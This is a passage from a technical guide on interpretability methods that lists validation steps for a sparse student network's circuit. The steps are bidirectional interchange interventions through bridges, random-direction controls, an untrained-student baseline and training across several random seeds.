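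2. Run interchange interventions in both directions. As before, let $T(x; x')$ be the teacher's output on $x$ when one internal value comes from its own run on $x'$, and define $S(x; x')$ in the same way for the student. Let $T_S(x; x')$ be the teacher's output when that value comes from the student's run on $x'$ through the bridge, and let $S_T(x; x')$ be the reverse. The student passes if
$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(T(x;x') \,\|\, T_S(x;x')\big) \approx 0 \quad\text{and}\quad D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(S(x;x') \,\|\, S_T(x;x')\big) \approx 0$$
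for many held-out pairs. The adding networks fail both parts. The teacher gives 12 with its own value and 13 with the student's. With the best linear bridge in the other direction, the student gives 9 with its own value and 9.5 with the teacher's. The pairs should be ones for which a network's own swap clearly changes its answer, because otherwise almost any bridge will pass. Finding the right part of the teacher to swap takes a search of its own, and researchers should use separate examples for that search.

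3. Compare the bridge with random directions. Change the teacher by the same amount in directions that have nothing to do with the circuit. A completely random direction is a weak control, since in a wide network it will barely overlap with anything the teacher uses. The decoder's rows for other active channels are a harder comparison. If $p$ is the probability of the new answer after each change, a useful summary is
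$$\frac{p_{\text{bridge}} - p_{\text{control}}}{p_{\text{own}} - p_{\text{control}}},$$
where $p_{\text{own}}$ comes from swapping the teacher's own value. If the bridge raises the probability of a single quote to 0.70, the other rows raise it to 0.05 and the teacher's own value raises it to 0.95, the bridge achieves 72% of the possible effect.

4. Repeat the tests with an untrained student. Give a student random weights with the same sparsity, keep them fixed, and train only the bridges. If the teacher responds just as well to changes in this student, the effect comes from the bridges and the input tokens, and the trained student's circuit deserves no credit for it. The researcher should search the untrained student for its best channel as thoroughly as they searched the trained one.

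5. Train several students from different random seeds, and extract a circuit from each. Sheng and Fu included three seeds at each of five levels of sparsity when they compared networks through bridges, with models of about 416 million parameters. For a very sparse student, the cost of training may limit this test to small teachers or narrow tasks. If two students pass every other test but work in different ways, those tests were too weak to identify the teacher's mechanism. The researcher should then look for an intervention on which the two students disagree and try it on the teacher.
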